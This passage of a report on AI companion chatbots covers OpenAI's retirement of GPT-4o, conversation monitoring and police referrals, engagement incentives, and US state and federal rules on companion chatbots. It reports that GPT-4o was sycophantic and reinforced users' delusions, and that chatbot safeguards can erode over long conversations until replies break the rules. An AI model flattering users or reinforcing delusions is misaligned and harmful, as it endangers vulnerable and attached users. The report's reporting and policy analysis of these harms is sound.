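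Outsiders cannot easily tell which approach works best. Common Sense Media tested all four companies' chatbots with teenage accounts in November 2025, but the companies have changed their products or models since then.

### Retiring GPT-4o

A developer can also withdraw a model that people have become attached to. OpenAI first tried this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

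On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It had also given newer models more warmth and let users adjust their tone. There were safety reasons to remove GPT-4o too, although OpenAI did not present the decision as a safety measure. The model had often reinforced delusions in outside tests, and it was at issue in several lawsuits.

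The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions, and others campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o". Some described the model as a friend or partner, while others said it had helped them through illness or loneliness. OpenAI removed the model the day before Valentine's Day, after giving users two weeks' notice.

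Removing a companion can itself hurt people. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted as though they had lost a partner and that their posts about mental health became more negative. The heavily attached users whom the developer most wants to protect are also the most likely to grieve. But keeping a sycophantic model available indefinitely would let their attachment grow and expose others to the same risk.

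OpenAI might have reduced the harm by giving longer notice, changing the tone gradually and sending users a message suggesting other support. It appears to have published nothing on how GPT-4o's users fared afterwards, so nobody can say whether the retirement helped them on balance. The company could have surveyed volunteers before and after the change to find out.

### Long conversations, privacy and engagement

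OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules. Separate classifiers help because they do not take part in the conversation, so they are less likely to weaken as it goes on.

To detect more users at risk, developers have to monitor conversations more closely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that when ChatGPT detects a plan to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police. In 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Users who fear that someone is reading their conversations may stop confiding in the chatbot, and classifiers then cannot detect that they are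 in danger.

In a news report that OpenAI cited, Rijo writes that a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in detention after OpenAI passed information about his conversations to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The referral may have saved a child's life. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could matter a great deal if the chatbot encouraged him.

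Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy always conflict. Better model training and break reminders based only on session length avoid the conflict, because they protect users without anyone reading their messages or guessing their age.

Critics also doubt that companies will make their chatbots less engaging when they earn money from subscriptions and advertising. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent and wants people to leave once they have done what they came for. When it announced advertising in January 2026, it promised not to show ads to users it believed were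 under 18 or alongside conversations about mental health. These promises address some of the worst incentives, but a company can keep them and still try to get more people to return each day.

### What officials and the law require

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and direct warnings to users who had received harmful replies. They also wanted companies to handle mental health incidents as they handle cybersecurity incidents, with published procedures and response times. No developer's safety framework treats the two harms this similarly. The letter was not legally binding, but the attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law, and several states have since sued OpenAI.

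The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The orders did not require the companies to change their products.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, does impose duties. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT plausibly qualifies, although a company could dispute this. Operators must:

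- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

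People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Operators must remind adults as well as minors that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that.

The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so reminders every three hours will reach only people with extreme habits. California's extra duties towards minors also apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so they do not protect a teenager registered as an adult, and companies have little legal reason to check ages more carefully.

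From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These will be the first such figures the law requires companies to produce. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress or that classifiers have become better at detecting it. Operators will not have to report whether anyone who received a referral got help.
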